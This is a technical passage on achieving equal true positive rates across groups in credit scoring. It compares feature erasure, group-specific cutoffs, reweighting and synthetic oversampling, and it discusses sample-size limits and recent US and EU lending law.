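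In a linear regression on one feature whose average differs between two groups by μ standard deviations, the subtraction preserves 1/(1 + p(1 − p)μ²) of the explained variation, where p is one group's share of the population. For μ = 1, this is 80% with groups of equal size and about 95% when one group makes up 5% of people. Correcting for a small group therefore removes little predictive power on average, although the formula assumes that the lender knows who belongs to it. Membership is hard to guess from a proxy. If the proxy is normally distributed, two equally large groups have to lie about 3.3 standard deviations apart on it before the best guess is right for 95% of people.

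Kernel methods fit curved boundaries by running a linear method on a much larger set of implicit features. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (Störck, Hinder and Hammer, 2026) applies INLP to kernel methods. Its version handles continuous protected traits, so it can use age in years instead of splitting people at 25. The paper compares this version with ordinary linear projection followed by the same curved model, using both to predict incomes in Montana. After some number of rounds, linear projection kept increasing the prediction error without making the model fairer. The kernel version continued to improve because it could remove the curved part of the relationship with age. It must store a number for every pair of people, or 10.7 billion numbers for the 103,481 Chicago mortgage applications.

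Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) go further in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* and search for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match. On the biographies, a mild setting reduced the typical TPR gap from 15.6 points to 10.4 and accuracy from 79.5% to 72.7%. The strongest setting reduced the gap to 6.6 points and accuracy to 53.4%. They warn that the TPR gap can be a poor measure when the outcome and the group are highly correlated, because strong erasure then inevitably damages the prediction.

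More thorough erasure has the same central difficulty. Suppose defaulters' features have distribution P₁ and repayers' features have distribution P₀, and both are the same in each group. A group with default rate π then has the overall distribution πP₁ + (1 − π)P₀. The two groups' distributions are equal only if (π_A − π_B)(P₁ − P₀) = 0. If the default rates differ, P₁ must equal P₀, and no model could tell defaulters from repayers. Linear erasure at least leaves any nonlinear signal in the data.

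There is little evidence from credit data. *Efficient Fair Principal Component Analysis* (2019) tested its method on the Taiwanese card data, with sex and marital status as protected attributes, but omitted the default label from the analysis, so the compression itself could not target equal TPRs. Kleindessner and colleagues' test sets included German Credit, which has small cells. The 2025 and 2026 papers use other kinds of data. Tierny and colleagues used crime, law school and hospital data, and Störck and colleagues used crime, income and commuting data. Lin and Booth name benchmarks on income, reoffending and heart rhythm, and the two 2025 erasure papers worked mainly with text. None of these papers reports a TPR gap for loan default before and after a linear correction.

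The Taiwanese data would allow such a test. A 30% test split contains about 860 male and 1,130 female defaulters, enough to measure the TPR gap between the sexes to within about 4 percentage points if the TPR is 70%.

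## Setting a separate cutoff for each group

Subtracting each group's mean from the features gives each group its own cutoff, but the group averages determine where that cutoff falls. A lender that wants equal TPRs can instead choose each group's cutoff directly, using the scores of people whose outcomes it already knows. Hardt and colleagues proposed this method in the paper that introduced equal opportunity. It is a form of post-processing because it changes the decisions without changing the trained model.

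If the lender knows exactly how scores are distributed in each group, separate cutoffs always achieve TPR parity. If it has to estimate the distributions from a few dozen positives, the cutoffs can easily miss parity by ten percentage points. Separate cutoffs also require the lender to know each applicant's group when it decides, and US law generally forbids lenders to use race or sex in that way.

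### Choosing the cutoffs

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each group, take people with known outcomes and calculate the TPR and FPR at every possible cutoff.
2. For each possible TPR, find the cutoff that produces it in each group.
3. Calculate what each matching set of cutoffs would cost the lender in bad loans and lost customers, and choose the cheapest.
4. If the scores are too coarse for any cutoff to give the chosen TPR, choose at random between the two nearest cutoffs.

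The invented lender has 1,000 applicants in group A and 200 in group B, and repayment is the positive outcome. Its usual rule approves everyone with a score of at least 0.80, which gives a TPR of 90% in group A and 80% in group B. If the scores come in bands of 0.05, the lender might find the following in group B.

| Cutoff for group B | Repayers approved, of 170 | TPR | Defaulters approved, of 30 | FPR |
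|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 136 | 80% | 9 | 30% |
| 0.75 | 146 | 86% | 12 | 40% |
| 0.70 | 160 | 94% | 17 | 57% |

To match group A's TPR, the lender has to approve 153 repayers in group B. A cutoff of 0.75 approves seven too few, and a cutoff of 0.70 approves seven too many. The lender can approve everyone who scores at least 0.75 and toss a coin for each applicant who scores from 0.70 up to 0.75. On average, this approves 153 repayers and 14.5 defaulters, for a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 48%.

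With finer scores, the lender doesn't need the coin. As the cutoff falls, the group's TPR rises through every value from 0% to 100%. This is true for any base rate and however poor the score, so the lender can always choose cutoffs that give every group the same TPR.

Equalized odds, which also requires equal FPRs, is harder to achieve because each group's cutoff determines both its TPR and its FPR. In group A, the shared cutoff gives a TPR of 90% with an FPR of 40%. Group B cannot have a TPR of 90% with an FPR below 48%, because the score separates its repayers from its defaulters less well. To equalize the FPRs while keeping the TPR at 90%, the lender would have to make worse decisions in group A.

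Suppose a stricter cutoff in group A would approve 88% of repayers and 38% of defaulters. The lender could apply it to a random five-sixths of the group and approve the remaining sixth regardless of score. Group A would then also have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 48%. Hardt and colleagues prove that, at any given FPR, a rule with equalized odds can have a TPR no higher than that of the group whose scores are least accurate at that FPR.

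They also prove that correcting the decisions afterwards adds little to the expected loss if the score is nearly as good as the best possible one. Let ε be the largest difference, across all cutoffs and all four cells, between the shares of people the two scores place above the cutoff. If the worst mistake has a loss of 1, the expected loss is at most 2√2 × ε higher than under the best possible fair rule, or about 0.03 higher for an ε of one percentage point. The score has to be this good in the smallest cell too, where the lender usually knows least about the score's quality.

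### FICO scores by race

Hardt and colleagues illustrated the method with 301,536 credit scores from 2003, of the kind commonly called FICO scores. They compared Asian, white, Hispanic and Black borrowers. They counted borrowers as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months, and treated repayment as the positive outcome. They assumed a lender that would break even at a default rate of 18%, which means a bad loan cost it about 4.6 times as much as refusing a good borrower.

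| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cutoff for each race | 100% |
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

With one cutoff for everyone, Black borrowers who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity removed that difference but reduced profit by 6.5 points. Equalized odds reduced profit by almost three times as much, because the lender could no longer benefit from its more accurate scores for white borrowers. It also made loans slightly harder to get for borrowers of every race who would have repaid.

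These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The scores are more than twenty years old, and the outcome was default on any account, which is far more common than default on a particular new loan. A score of 620, then a common cutoff for the best loan rates, corresponded to an 18% chance of default on some account but only about a 2% chance on a new loan. Most lenders also have to choose their cutoffs using data on far fewer than 300,000 people.

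### Cutoffs chosen from a few positives

Suppose a lender has 24 defaulters from a protected group, treats default as the positive outcome, and sets the cutoff at the 17th riskiest score among them. The cutoff catches 17 of the 24, for a TPR of 71%, but its TPR among future defaulters may differ.

The 24 scores divide the group's whole population of defaulters into 25 slices. The slices differ in size, but on average each holds the same share, and 17 of them lie above the cutoff. The true TPR is therefore 17/25, or 68%, on average. For a random sample of continuous scores, it follows a beta distribution with parameters 17 and 8. In general, if the cutoff catches k of n positives, the parameters are k and n − k + 1, and the standard deviation is

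SD = √(m(1 − m)/(n + 2)), where m = k/(n + 1).

For 17 of 24 this is about 9 points, and 95% of the time the true TPR lies between 49% and 84%.

The other group's cutoff is uncertain too. A lender using the German test split could choose cutoffs that catch 17 of the 24 younger defaulters and 47 of the 66 older ones, which is 71% of each. The gap in the tuning data is nearly zero, but among new borrowers it would average about nine points and exceed ten points more than a third of the time. If the true gap under the shared rule was only five points, setting separate cutoffs this way would on average make it bigger.

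The table gives the error for three sets of tuning data, with default as the positive outcome and a target TPR of 70%. The second row applies if the lender uses cross-validation to get a prediction for every defaulter in the file.

| Tuning data | Defaulters in each group | Standard deviation of the gap in use | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit by age, 30% split | 24 and 66 | 11 points | 21 points |
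| German Credit by age, whole file | 80 and 220 | 6 points | 12 points |
| Taiwan cards by sex, 30% split | about 860 and 1,130 | 2 points | 4 points |

Equalising the TPR for repayment is usually easier, because there are more repayers than defaulters. The invented lender sets group B's cutoff using data from 170 repayers. If 153 of them pass, the true TPR has a standard deviation of only 2.3 percentage points.

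A lender cannot check the correction on the data it used to choose the cutoffs, because it chose them to make the gap there zero. It needs a second set of defaulters for testing, and a small group may not have enough for both. With 24 younger and 66 older defaulters for tuning and as many again for testing, the errors from choosing the cutoffs and from measuring the result combine to about 15 points. Even if the method works as intended, the measured gap would exceed ten points about half the time.

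These calculations assume that the lender did not train the model on the tuning cases. If it did, the model has partly memorised them, and its scores look more accurate than they will be for new applicants.

### Corrections that failed on new data

Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, tested how well fairness corrections carry over to new cases. They ran one experiment on each of nine datasets, including German Credit and a file of loan defaults. In each they trained random forests on 100 different splits of the data and applied three corrections:

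- reweighting the training cases;
- a post-processing method for equalized odds, which reverses some of the model's yes-or-no predictions at random, with different probabilities for each group;
- a more general post-processing method that can target other fairness measures.

In four of the nine experiments, including the one on loan defaults, none of the three corrections reached full fairness on the test data. In nearly every experiment, fairness varied widely from split to split, and on many splits the corrected model was less fair than the original. The uncertainty in the fairness measure was usually about ten times the uncertainty in accuracy, so a correction could easily succeed on one split and fail on another.

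Agrawal and colleagues also applied the corrections at less than full strength. In 12 of the 27 combinations of experiment and correction, a partial correction gave a fairer model on new data than the full one.

A simple calculation shows why this can happen. Let g be the true gap and s the standard error of the lender's estimate of it. If the lender corrects a share λ of the gap it measures, the mean squared gap that remains is

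(1 − λ)²g² + λ²s².

This is smallest when λ = g²/(g² + s²). With a true gap of 10 points and the 10.7-point error from the German split, the best share is about 47%. The typical remaining gap is then 7.3 points, compared with 10 if the lender does nothing and 10.7 if it corrects in full. With the 2-point error from the Taiwanese split, the best share is 96%, so there is little reason to correct only part of the gap. The lender doesn't know g, so it can only guess the best share.

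To explain the instability, Agrawal and colleagues derive a formula for the variance of a measured combination of prediction error and unfairness. One term contains 1/π, where π is a group's share of the data, so that term makes the variance grow in proportion to 1/π and the standard deviation in proportion to 1/√π. They later write that the standard deviation grows in proportion to 1/π, which doesn't follow from the formula. For a group that makes up 5% of the data instead of 50%, the term makes the standard deviation about 3.2 times as large, not ten times as their later statement implies.

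The formula also describes the error in measuring a fixed classifier, so it explains failed corrections only indirectly, through the noisy measurements they rely on. For a TPR, the relevant share is smaller than π because a TPR is calculated only from the group's positives.

The experiments provide less evidence about TPR parity than their number suggests, because only the one on student performance used an equivalent measure, the ratio of the groups' false negative rates. On German Credit, the researchers compared false omission rates, the share of people labelled negative who are actually positive, and grouped borrowers by marital status, which comes from that file's faulty variable for sex and marital status. Two of the three corrections targeted a fixed standard, often not the one the researchers used to judge them, so some of the failures reflect this mismatch rather than sampling error.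 The broader finding that a correction may work on one split and fail on the next agrees with what the beta distribution predicts for small cells.

### When correcting afterwards is the wrong step

Srebro, who had helped propose separate cutoffs, published *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* with Blake Woodworth and two other colleagues in 2017. They studied how to meet equalized odds with a finite sample. Their guarantees depend on the number of cases in the smallest combination of group and outcome, not in the whole sample. They also proved that correcting a classifier after training can be far from optimal.

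As an extreme example, suppose half of all applicants repay and a model can use only one of two features. The first reveals the applicant's group and predicts repayment correctly 90% of the time. The second is correct 88% of the time. Among applicants who repay, the second feature has the same distribution in both groups, and the same is true among those who default. A lender that looks only at accuracy picks the first feature, and the model then approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other.

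Adjusting those decisions cannot equalise TPRs and keep the model accurate, because the model gives every applicant within a group the same label. The lender can equalise TPRs only by approving the same proportion of each group at random, which makes its decisions correct half the time. If the lender had considered fairness during training, it could have used the other feature and achieved 88% accuracy with equal TPRs.

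Woodworth and his co-authors therefore recommend that a lender split the data in two, train a model under an approximate fairness constraint on the first half, and correct its decisions on the second. This is consistent with the 2016 result, which applies when the score is already close to the best possible one and draws on all the features. A detailed credit score is much closer to that ideal than a model with a single yes-or-no feature. Because the procedure divides the rare positives between the two halves, it is hardest to use where a group has few of them.

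### Lower-income neighbourhoods in the United States

The most direct test on credit data is *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. It compared borrowers in lower-income neighbourhoods with everyone else. A neighbourhood counted as lower-income if its median income was below 80% of the surrounding metropolitan area's. The credit records include neither race nor sex, so the study does not test cutoffs for a legally protected group.

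The researchers used quarterly records from 2000 to 2021 for one in every 2,000 Americans with a credit file. They left out people who were already at least 90 days behind on a debt, and counted repayment over the next two years as the positive outcome. Among borrowers up to date with their payments, 14.0% of those in lower-income neighbourhoods defaulted, compared with 7.8% of those elsewhere. Because the records cover all of a person's debts, the researchers could see whether people repaid even if the hypothetical lender would have refused them. They had to assume that people would treat a new loan as they treated their existing ones.

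The researchers trained two models, a logistic regression and a set of boosted trees, on two years of data at a time. In the most recent training period, the boosted-tree model with a single cutoff approved 85% of repayers in lower-income neighbourhoods and 91% in other neighbourhoods. The researchers kept the cutoff for other neighbourhoods and lowered the one for lower-income neighbourhoods until the TPR there was also about 91%. In Hardt and colleagues' version, the lender would usually raise the cutoff slightly for the group with the higher TPR, which costs the lender less but means refusing some repayers it would otherwise have approved.

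The correction also worked on new data. The researchers applied each pair of cutoffs to records from two to four years after the training period and combined the results from eight such periods. The TPR gap was about 7 points for the logistic regression with one cutoff and about zero for the boosted trees with separate cutoffs. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over eight periods, but there is no sign of the instability that Agrawal and colleagues found.

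Sample size is a likely reason. Meursault and colleagues do not give the number of people in their sample, but if about 200 million Americans have a credit file, it would contain roughly 100,000 people in each quarter, including about 13,000 repayers in lower-income neighbourhoods. When a cutoff is chosen from that many repayers, its true TPR has a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of a percentage point. Changes in the economy between periods would then matter more than chance.

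For every 1,000 borrowers in lower-income neighbourhoods, the new cutoff approved 96 more who repaid and 18 more who defaulted. The researchers count the extra defaulters as harmed by the change, since a default damages a person's access to credit for years. They estimate that closing the gap costs the lender about 0.6% of its profit, with each bad loan cancelling the gain from four good ones.

These results are inconsistent. On that measure, the 18 extra defaults cancel 72 good loans, leaving a gain of 24, so profit should have risen. With a default rate of 14%, the 96 extra approvals would also raise the TPR by about 11 points, but the gap was only six or seven points. The study is therefore better evidence that separate cutoffs can equalise TPRs than of how much profit they cost.

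Meursault and colleagues suggest that lenders introduce separate cutoffs together with a better model. In their results, boosted trees with equal TPRs earned slightly more than a logistic regression with one cutoff. If the 0.6% estimate is right, a lender that already uses the better model would still lose some profit by equalising TPRs.

### What US law allows

To apply separate cutoffs, a lender must know each applicant's group when it decides on the application. Two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their race or sex. With a shared rule, the lender can use data on protected traits to build and test the rule, then decide on applications without that data.

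The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in every aspect of a credit transaction. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements the Act. The amended text, in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age to predict risk, as long as it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. The system cannot use any other protected trait as a variable. Even the exception for age might not cover a cutoff meant to equalise TPRs rather than to predict repayment.

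Setting cutoffs by a neutral trait such as neighbourhood income can still be unlawful. The amended commentary prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected trait if the lender intends them to advantage or disadvantage people with that trait. A lower cutoff for poorer neighbourhoods might therefore be lawful if the lender aims to serve those neighbourhoods, but unlawful if it aims to approve more Black applicants.

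Meursault and colleagues had suggested another route, the special purpose credit programme. The Act allows lenders to set up such programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit, and before 2026 a programme could use race or sex to decide eligibility. The amended rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to do so. For other protected traits, the lender must have evidence that each participant would otherwise have been denied the loan because of the trait. In June 2026, the CFPB also withdrew its earlier guidance on setting up these programmes, as PYMNTS reported in *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026).

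The same rule removed a reason for lenders to look for TPR gaps. Regulation B used to include an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group without sufficient justification. The CFPB now holds that the Act covers only intentional discrimination. Mortgage lenders still face claims based on effects under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court has ruled that it allows them.

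The amended rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but two lawsuits challenge it. In the first, filed in May, the National Fair Housing Alliance argues in *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026) that the rule in effect abolishes the right Congress gave for-profit lenders to offer special programmes. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. If the plaintiffs win, the effects test and the wider special programmes could return. Using different cutoffs by race or sex in ordinary lending would remain just as legally doubtful, because the Act itself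 forbids discrimination on those grounds.

### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, under the heading of access to essential services. Their providers will have to look for and correct bias in the data. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in this category, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

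The amendment also added Article 4a to the EU AI Act. This article allows providers of high-risk systems to exceptionally process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards for people's rights. One condition is that they could not do this with other data, including synthetic data. EU data protection law counts ethnicity, religion and health as sensitive, but not sex or age.

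This permission helps a lender measure a TPR gap between ethnic groups. It less clearly allows separate cutoffs, which require the lender to consult each new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the rule is in use. The 2024 version required providers to delete the data once they had corrected the bias, which suits a one-off adjustment to a model better than a permanent rule. Equality law separately governs whether a lender may treat people differently because of a trait, even if the lender has permission to process data about it.

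### Arguments for and against separate cutoffs

The main argument for separate cutoffs is that they move some of the burden of an inaccurate score from applicants to the lender. Under a shared cutoff, creditworthy people in a group with poor data are wrongly refused, and they can do little to improve the lender's model. With equal TPRs, the lender loses more money through extra defaults. It can reduce those losses by collecting better information, so Hardt and colleagues argue that the method gives the right party a reason to improve the score. This incentive is weak for a very small group, however, because the lender's losses shrink with the group's size.

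A lender can also apply separate cutoffs to a score it buys from another company without knowing how the score works. It can close only part of the gap in true positive rates if closing all of it costs too much. Unlike synthetic data, separate cutoffs leave the training data and the model unchanged.

Opponents can argue that two applicants with the same chance of repaying should get the same decision. When base rates differ, separate cutoffs violate this principle, and precision usually falls in the group with the lower cutoff. Some of the additional borrowers default, and those defaults mostly harm the group the policy is meant to help. Supporters can reply that a score predicts less well for some groups than for others, so equal scores don't reflect equally good evidence about two people. The two sides disagree partly about whether a lender should give equal treatment to applicants with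 equal scores or to applicants who would repay.

Another objection is that separate cutoffs do not depend on why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues describe two situations that produce identical data on scores, groups and outcomes. In one, the score combines evidence about finances with a feature that only reveals the group, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. Separate cutoffs then undo the effect of that feature. In the other, the score measures only wealth, which fully determines the chance of repayment but differs on average between the groups. Separate cutoffs then favour an applicant from one group over an equally wealthy applicant from the other. A lender that sees only scores, groups and outcomes cannot tell these situations apart. It would need to know what the features mean and how they affect repayment.

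For this reason, Hardt and colleagues treat a TPR gap as a sign that something needs investigation rather than as proof of unfairness. They also advise lenders to use separate cutoffs only when they can no longer get better features or more data.

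## Reweighting, resampling and synthetic cases

A lender can change the training data so that rare cases count for more, instead of setting separate cutoffs after training. It can give rare cases larger weights, copy them, or create artificial cases that resemble them. The lender needs to know people's groups only while it builds the model, and can then apply one rule to everyone. These methods can move the decision boundary a long way and sometimes narrow a TPR gap, but they cannot make up for a shortage of real cases. If a group has 30 positives in the training data, the model still learns about that group's positives from those 30 people.

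### Weights that equalise the four cells

A model learns by minimising its total loss, a measure of error added up over the training cases. To reweight the data, the lender multiplies each case's loss by a weight. If there are n cases in total and n_c in a cell, the weight that makes all four cells count equally is

w = n / (4 × n_c).

The table applies this to the most unequal base rates Ma and colleagues simulated, where 30 of group B's 3,000 cases are positive.

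| Cell | Cases | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 |
| Group A, negative | 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 |
| Group B, positive | 30 | 50 | 1,500 |
| Group B, negative | 2,970 | 0.505 | 1,500 |

In 2012, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed milder weights that equalise the groups' base rates but preserve the overall base rate and the groups' sizes. Each weight is the group's share of the data times the outcome's share, divided by the share of cases with both that group and that outcome. For group B's positives, this gives 25.5 instead of 50.

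The earlier example with normal distributions shows what each set of weights does. The two groups are the same size and have default rates of 30% and 10%. Without weights, a model that can infer the group catches 57% of defaulters in the first group and 24% in the second. The milder weights make the default rate look like 20% in both groups, so the model catches 43% of defaulters in each, the same as an unweighted model that cannot infer the group. Equalising all four cells makes both rates look like 50%. The TPR rises to 77% in both groups, but the model wrongly flags 23% of repayers in each, up from 9.4% in the first group and 1.3% in the second without weights.

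A lender could get the same decisions from the unweighted model with cutoffs at default probabilities of 30% and 10%. Full balancing therefore works much like separate cutoffs here, except that the model infers the group from other features. Balancing also produces scores that don't match actual default rates. If the lender converts them back to true probabilities, for example to set interest rates, and then applies one cutoff to them, the gap returns.

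### What 30 people can tell a model

Survey statisticians measure the information in weighted data by its effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise average:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size for group B's positives is (30 × 50)² / (30 × 50²) = 30. The weight cancels out, so any other weight shared by all 30 people would give the same result. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1 among these people, its estimated average has a standard error of 0.18. Software that treats the weights as a count of 1,500 people would report 0.026, about a seventh of the correct value.

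By this formula, the weights reduce the effective size of the whole dataset from 6,000 to 457. Each of group B's 30 positives now counts as much as 99 of its negatives, so a few unusual people can shift the decision boundary for everyone. A flexible model may memorise them.

Copying each of the 30 people 50 times has the same effect as giving each a weight of 50. But if the lender copies people before splitting the data, the same person can appear in both the training set and the test set, and the TPR will look better than it is. Deleting cases from the larger cells also balances the data, but with 30 in the smallest cell, it would leave only 120 of the 6,000 cases.

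### Interpolated and generated cases

The best-known way to create artificial cases is SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, which Chawla and colleagues introduced in 2002. Applied within one cell, it works as follows:

1. Pick a real case and find its nearest neighbours in the same cell, often five or ten of them.
2. Choose one of those neighbours at random.
3. Create a new case at a random point on the straight line between the two.

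For example, suppose one defaulter has an income of $30,000 and debts of $10,000, and a neighbour has an income of $40,000 and debts of $6,000. A new defaulter placed a quarter of the way from the first to the second has an income of $32,500 and debts of $9,000.

With 30 real cases and ten neighbours each, every synthetic case SMOTE creates lies on one of at most 300 lines between real cases. The synthetic cases also vary too little. If SMOTE paired real cases at random instead of choosing neighbours, the synthetic ones would have only two-thirds of the real variance. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of research on the method, reports that a critical study and its follow-up found synthetic cases were often closer to majority cases held back from training than to minority ones. Only 6 of the 71 studies the review examined checked for this directly.

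Other methods learn a model of the data and draw new cases from it. Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness*, compared SMOTE with four of these. One fits a distribution to each feature and then models the correlations between features. CTGAN trains one neural network to produce cases and another to distinguish them from real ones. TVAE compresses each case into a few numbers and learns to rebuild it from them. CART, which did best in most of the tests, builds a decision tree for each column in turn and samples from its leaves.

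Ma and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data and a perfect generator, adding cases to a cell is equivalent to raising its weight. In a finite sample, a generator can add new combinations of features, which fill in sparse regions and can give a smoother decision boundary. Those combinations depend on an assumption, such as that people halfway between two defaulters would also default. A generator adds information only if it learned something from other data, perhaps another lender's records. What it learned helps if the small group resembles the people in those data, but a lender with 30 positives has little chance of checking whether it does.

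### When balancing narrows the gap

Ma and colleagues had already shown how unequal base rates and group sizes can open a TPR gap under a shared rule. They then asked when bringing all four cells up to the size of the largest would narrow it. If group A has the higher base rate, π_A, their theorem says that the gap shrinks by at least

K × [ln(1 + 4 × (group B's share of the population) × (difference in base rates)) + c × (group A's share of the negatives − ½) + ln((1 − π_A)/π_A)] − C × √ε.

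The three terms in the brackets come from equalising the base rates, the group sizes and the outcomes. The last part accounts for the harm from imperfect synthetic cases, where ε is the generator's error. This error matters most in the cells that need the most new cases. If ε is large, the bound no longer guarantees any improvement.

The theorem has the same conditions as the earlier ones, including that group B is over-represented among positives just below the cutoff. It also requires that neither base rate exceeds 50% and that group A has more than half of the negatives. The German, Taiwanese and Chicago files counted earlier fail at least one of these two added requirements, whichever outcome is treated as positive. If repayment or loan approval is positive, the base rates are above 50%. If default or denial is positive, the group with the higher base rate is smaller and has fewer negatives.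 Balancing may still narrow a gap in these files, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Even perfect balancing leaves a gap in true positive rates if defaulters' features differ between groups. Suppose repayers have a mean risk score of 0 in both groups, while defaulters average 1.5 in group A and 1.0 in group B, all with a standard deviation of 1. If the four combinations of group and outcome are weighted equally, the best shared cutoff is 0.64. It catches 80% of group A's defaulters and 64% of group B's, and more data would not close the gap.

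With a finite sample, the gap also differs from the one that ideal balancing would leave. Ma and colleagues prove that this difference approaches zero as the sample grows and the generator's error vanishes. They also prove that, for any large enough sample of n cases and any method, there is some population for which the expected difference is at least a constant times n^(−1/2). Halving the difference therefore takes about four times as many real cases, however much synthetic data is added.

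The limit covers learned cutoffs and randomised decisions as well as synthetic data, but only for procedures that learn about the population from the sample alone. A generator with relevant outside knowledge could do better. The limit applies to how closely a procedure can match the TPR gap under ideal balancing, not to how small the gap can be, since a lender that approves everyone has no TPR gap.

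### Choosing how much to add

Full balancing is only one possible mixture. Ma and colleagues also propose Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation (ACASA), which searches for a better one:

1. Start with the real data and no synthetic cases.
2. Try adding cases to one cell, or removing synthetic ones already added. In the simulations, each step was a fifth of the largest cell.
3. Train a model for each option and use cross-validation to estimate its TPR gap and accuracy on real cases.
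4. Discard options that lose too much accuracy compared with the original model, then take the one with the smallest gap.
5. If no single step helps enough, check nearby mixtures, and stop if none of those helps either.

The main test was the simulation that combined unequal base rates with unequal group sizes. The table gives averages over 200 runs. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that creates more synthetic cases where minority cases are surrounded by majority ones.

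| Method | TPR gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 28.0 points | 61.9% |
| Full balancing, weights | 23.6 points | 73.5% |
| Full balancing, SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.6% |
| Full balancing, ADASYN | 20.6 points | 75.8% |
| ACASA, weights | 16.7 points | 73.1% |
| ACASA, SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% |
| ACASA, ADASYN | 15.3 points | 75.2% |

The choice of mixture mattered more than the choice between weights and synthetic cases. Moving from full balancing to ACASA narrowed the gap by 5 to 7 points, while replacing weights with SMOTE narrowed it by about 2. About half of the original gap remained even with the best method. The accuracy figures overstate the benefit of balancing because all four cells count equally in the test set. On the real mixture of cases, a model trained on the original data may be more accurate.

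The smallest cell in this simulation had 1,000 real cases. When the researchers reduced group B's positives to 30, full balancing still gave a much smaller gap over most of the range, but the results became unstable near the end. They were also unstable when group B had only 60 people, half of them positives. Ma and colleagues note that synthetic cases made from the same few people add no independent information about the population.

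The shortage of positives also affects ACASA, because it has to measure the TPR gap at every step. With 30 positives in group B and three-fold cross-validation, each fold tests on ten of them. If the true TPR is 70%, the average estimate over the folds has a standard error of about 8 points. In the simulations, the search accepted any improvement above 0.3 points, so with 30 positives its choices would mostly reflect chance.

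The test on real data used 100 random splits of reoffending records, with six predictors and sex as the protected trait. ACASA ended with a smaller average gap than full balancing whether it used weights, SMOTE or a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic cases. Most of the improvement came from the first change ACASA accepted. The researchers then set separate cutoffs for men and women on top of each model. At a given limit on the gap, ACASA generally gave better predictions than full balancing, which sometimes did worse than training on the original data. A lender can therefore combine the two approaches, which leaves the cutoffs a smaller gap to close.

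### Results on the Taiwanese card data

Gittlin compared synthetic cases against separate cutoffs for men and women on the Taiwanese card data, using balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of negatives that the model labels correctly. These are the results for logistic regression.

| Training data | Single cutoff | Cutoffs by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.3% | 68.7% |
| With SMOTE cases | 65.0% | 66.3% |
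| With CTGAN cases | 61.9% | 67.6% |

Setting cutoffs on the original data worked better than SMOTE alone for six of the seven types of model, all except a nearest-neighbour method. For logistic regression, adding SMOTE cases before setting cutoffs worked worse than setting cutoffs alone, which is some evidence that the two methods have much the same effect.

However, the comparison gives separate cutoffs for men and women an advantage. Gittlin tuned these to maximise balanced accuracy but did not tune the single cutoff, so some of the gain probably came from moving the cutoff rather than from using a different one for each sex. Male and female default rates differ by only about three percentage points in these data, so one well-chosen cutoff for everyone might have done nearly as well. Gittlin also trained CTGAN for only five passes through the data.

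The experiment did not measure TPR parity, and two groups can have the same balanced accuracy but different TPRs. A group with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% has a balanced accuracy of 70%, and so does a group with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 10%. Gittlin also reported the balanced accuracy of the worse-off group, which was 68.3% with cutoffs and 64.3% with SMOTE, but the TPR gap cannot be calculated from those figures either.

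Panagiotou and colleagues measured TPR gaps on the same data, using boosted trees and default as the positive outcome. The gap between the sexes was 2.1 points with the original data. Across 20 combinations of generator and sampling plan, it ranged from 1.8 to 3.4 points and grew in 13. Sampling error alone is about 1.2 points, so most of these differences mean little. The original gap was so small that the experiment could hardly have shown an improvement.

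On German Credit, with good credit as the positive outcome, the gap was 5.1 points before and 3.3 to 6.3 points afterwards. The groups come from the dataset's faulty variable for sex and marital status.

Adding cases carelessly can make a gap much larger. In *Analyzing Data Bias through Data Augmentation*, Porphirio, dos Santos and colleagues deliberately distorted the Taiwanese data to test which models were robust to it. The training data contained 154 defaulters who were single women with a high school education. In one version, the researchers increased this number to about 5,000 without adding any repayers from the same subgroup.

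Boosted trees and a support vector machine with a curved boundary barely changed. In most linear models the differences between men and women grew, and the largest TPR gap reached 26 points. In the logistic regression, high school education rose from the 27th most important feature to the second. A linear model adds the same amount to the score of everyone with that education, so it cannot confine the change to single women. To avoid inflating a subgroup's default rate, a lender has to control the ratio of defaulters to repayers within it, as the four-cell weights do.

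### Fraud data with a rare outcome and a small group

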